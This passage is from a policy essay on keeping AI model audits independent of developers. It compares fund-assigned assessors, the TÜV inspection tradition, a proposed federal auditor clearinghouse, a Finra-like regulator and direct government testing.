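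However, METR's concessions in its pilot show that a fund can't buy access. Developers would have to accept whichever assessor the fund sent, even one whose last report they disliked.

Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from the TÜV, Germany's network of inspection bodies. It began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association after a fatal boiler explosion in 1865. A qualified technician could have spotted the boiler's fault, so the comparison suits security controls better than the risk of a catastrophe nobody has seen. TÜV SÜD and TÜV Nord, two companies from that tradition, were later suspended over their carbon audits. Their long experience of inspecting machines evidently didn't guarantee good judgement about additionality or rice farming.

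### Government assignment and direct testing

The proposal closest to the Gujarat reform is in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). It would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors, assign them to audits and fund the system with industry fees.

The fees would be opt-in. This is a serious weakness if developers can also opt out of assignment, because a developer with something to hide would be the least likely to volunteer. Congress could address this by requiring the largest developers to participate.

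Political influence is harder to remove. The Federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and it wants Congress to ensure that agencies can still oversee private auditors. An administration that wanted to help a favoured company could pressure the clearinghouse instead of the auditor. Assigning auditors by software, as Gujarat does, would leave officials less room to interfere, though they would still decide whom to accredit.

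Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was weighing a different kind of intermediary, an independent regulator that would vet AI models with input from the industry. The idea is based on Finra, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. How much such a regulator would improve on the client-pays model depends on how much control that input would give developers.

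A government could also do the testing itself, as Britain's AI Security Institute does, so that no auditor depends on a developer's fees. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, supporters of licensed verifiers answer that the United States can't just pay its own testing centre, CAISI, to do this, because "the tests don't exist yet". They have a point about the remaining risk, for which nobody has a settled test. But private verifiers would lack that test too, and evaluators can already test many capabilities and security controls. A government could pay several competing groups to invent new tests and have its own staff run them, so that no tester would need another contract from the developer.
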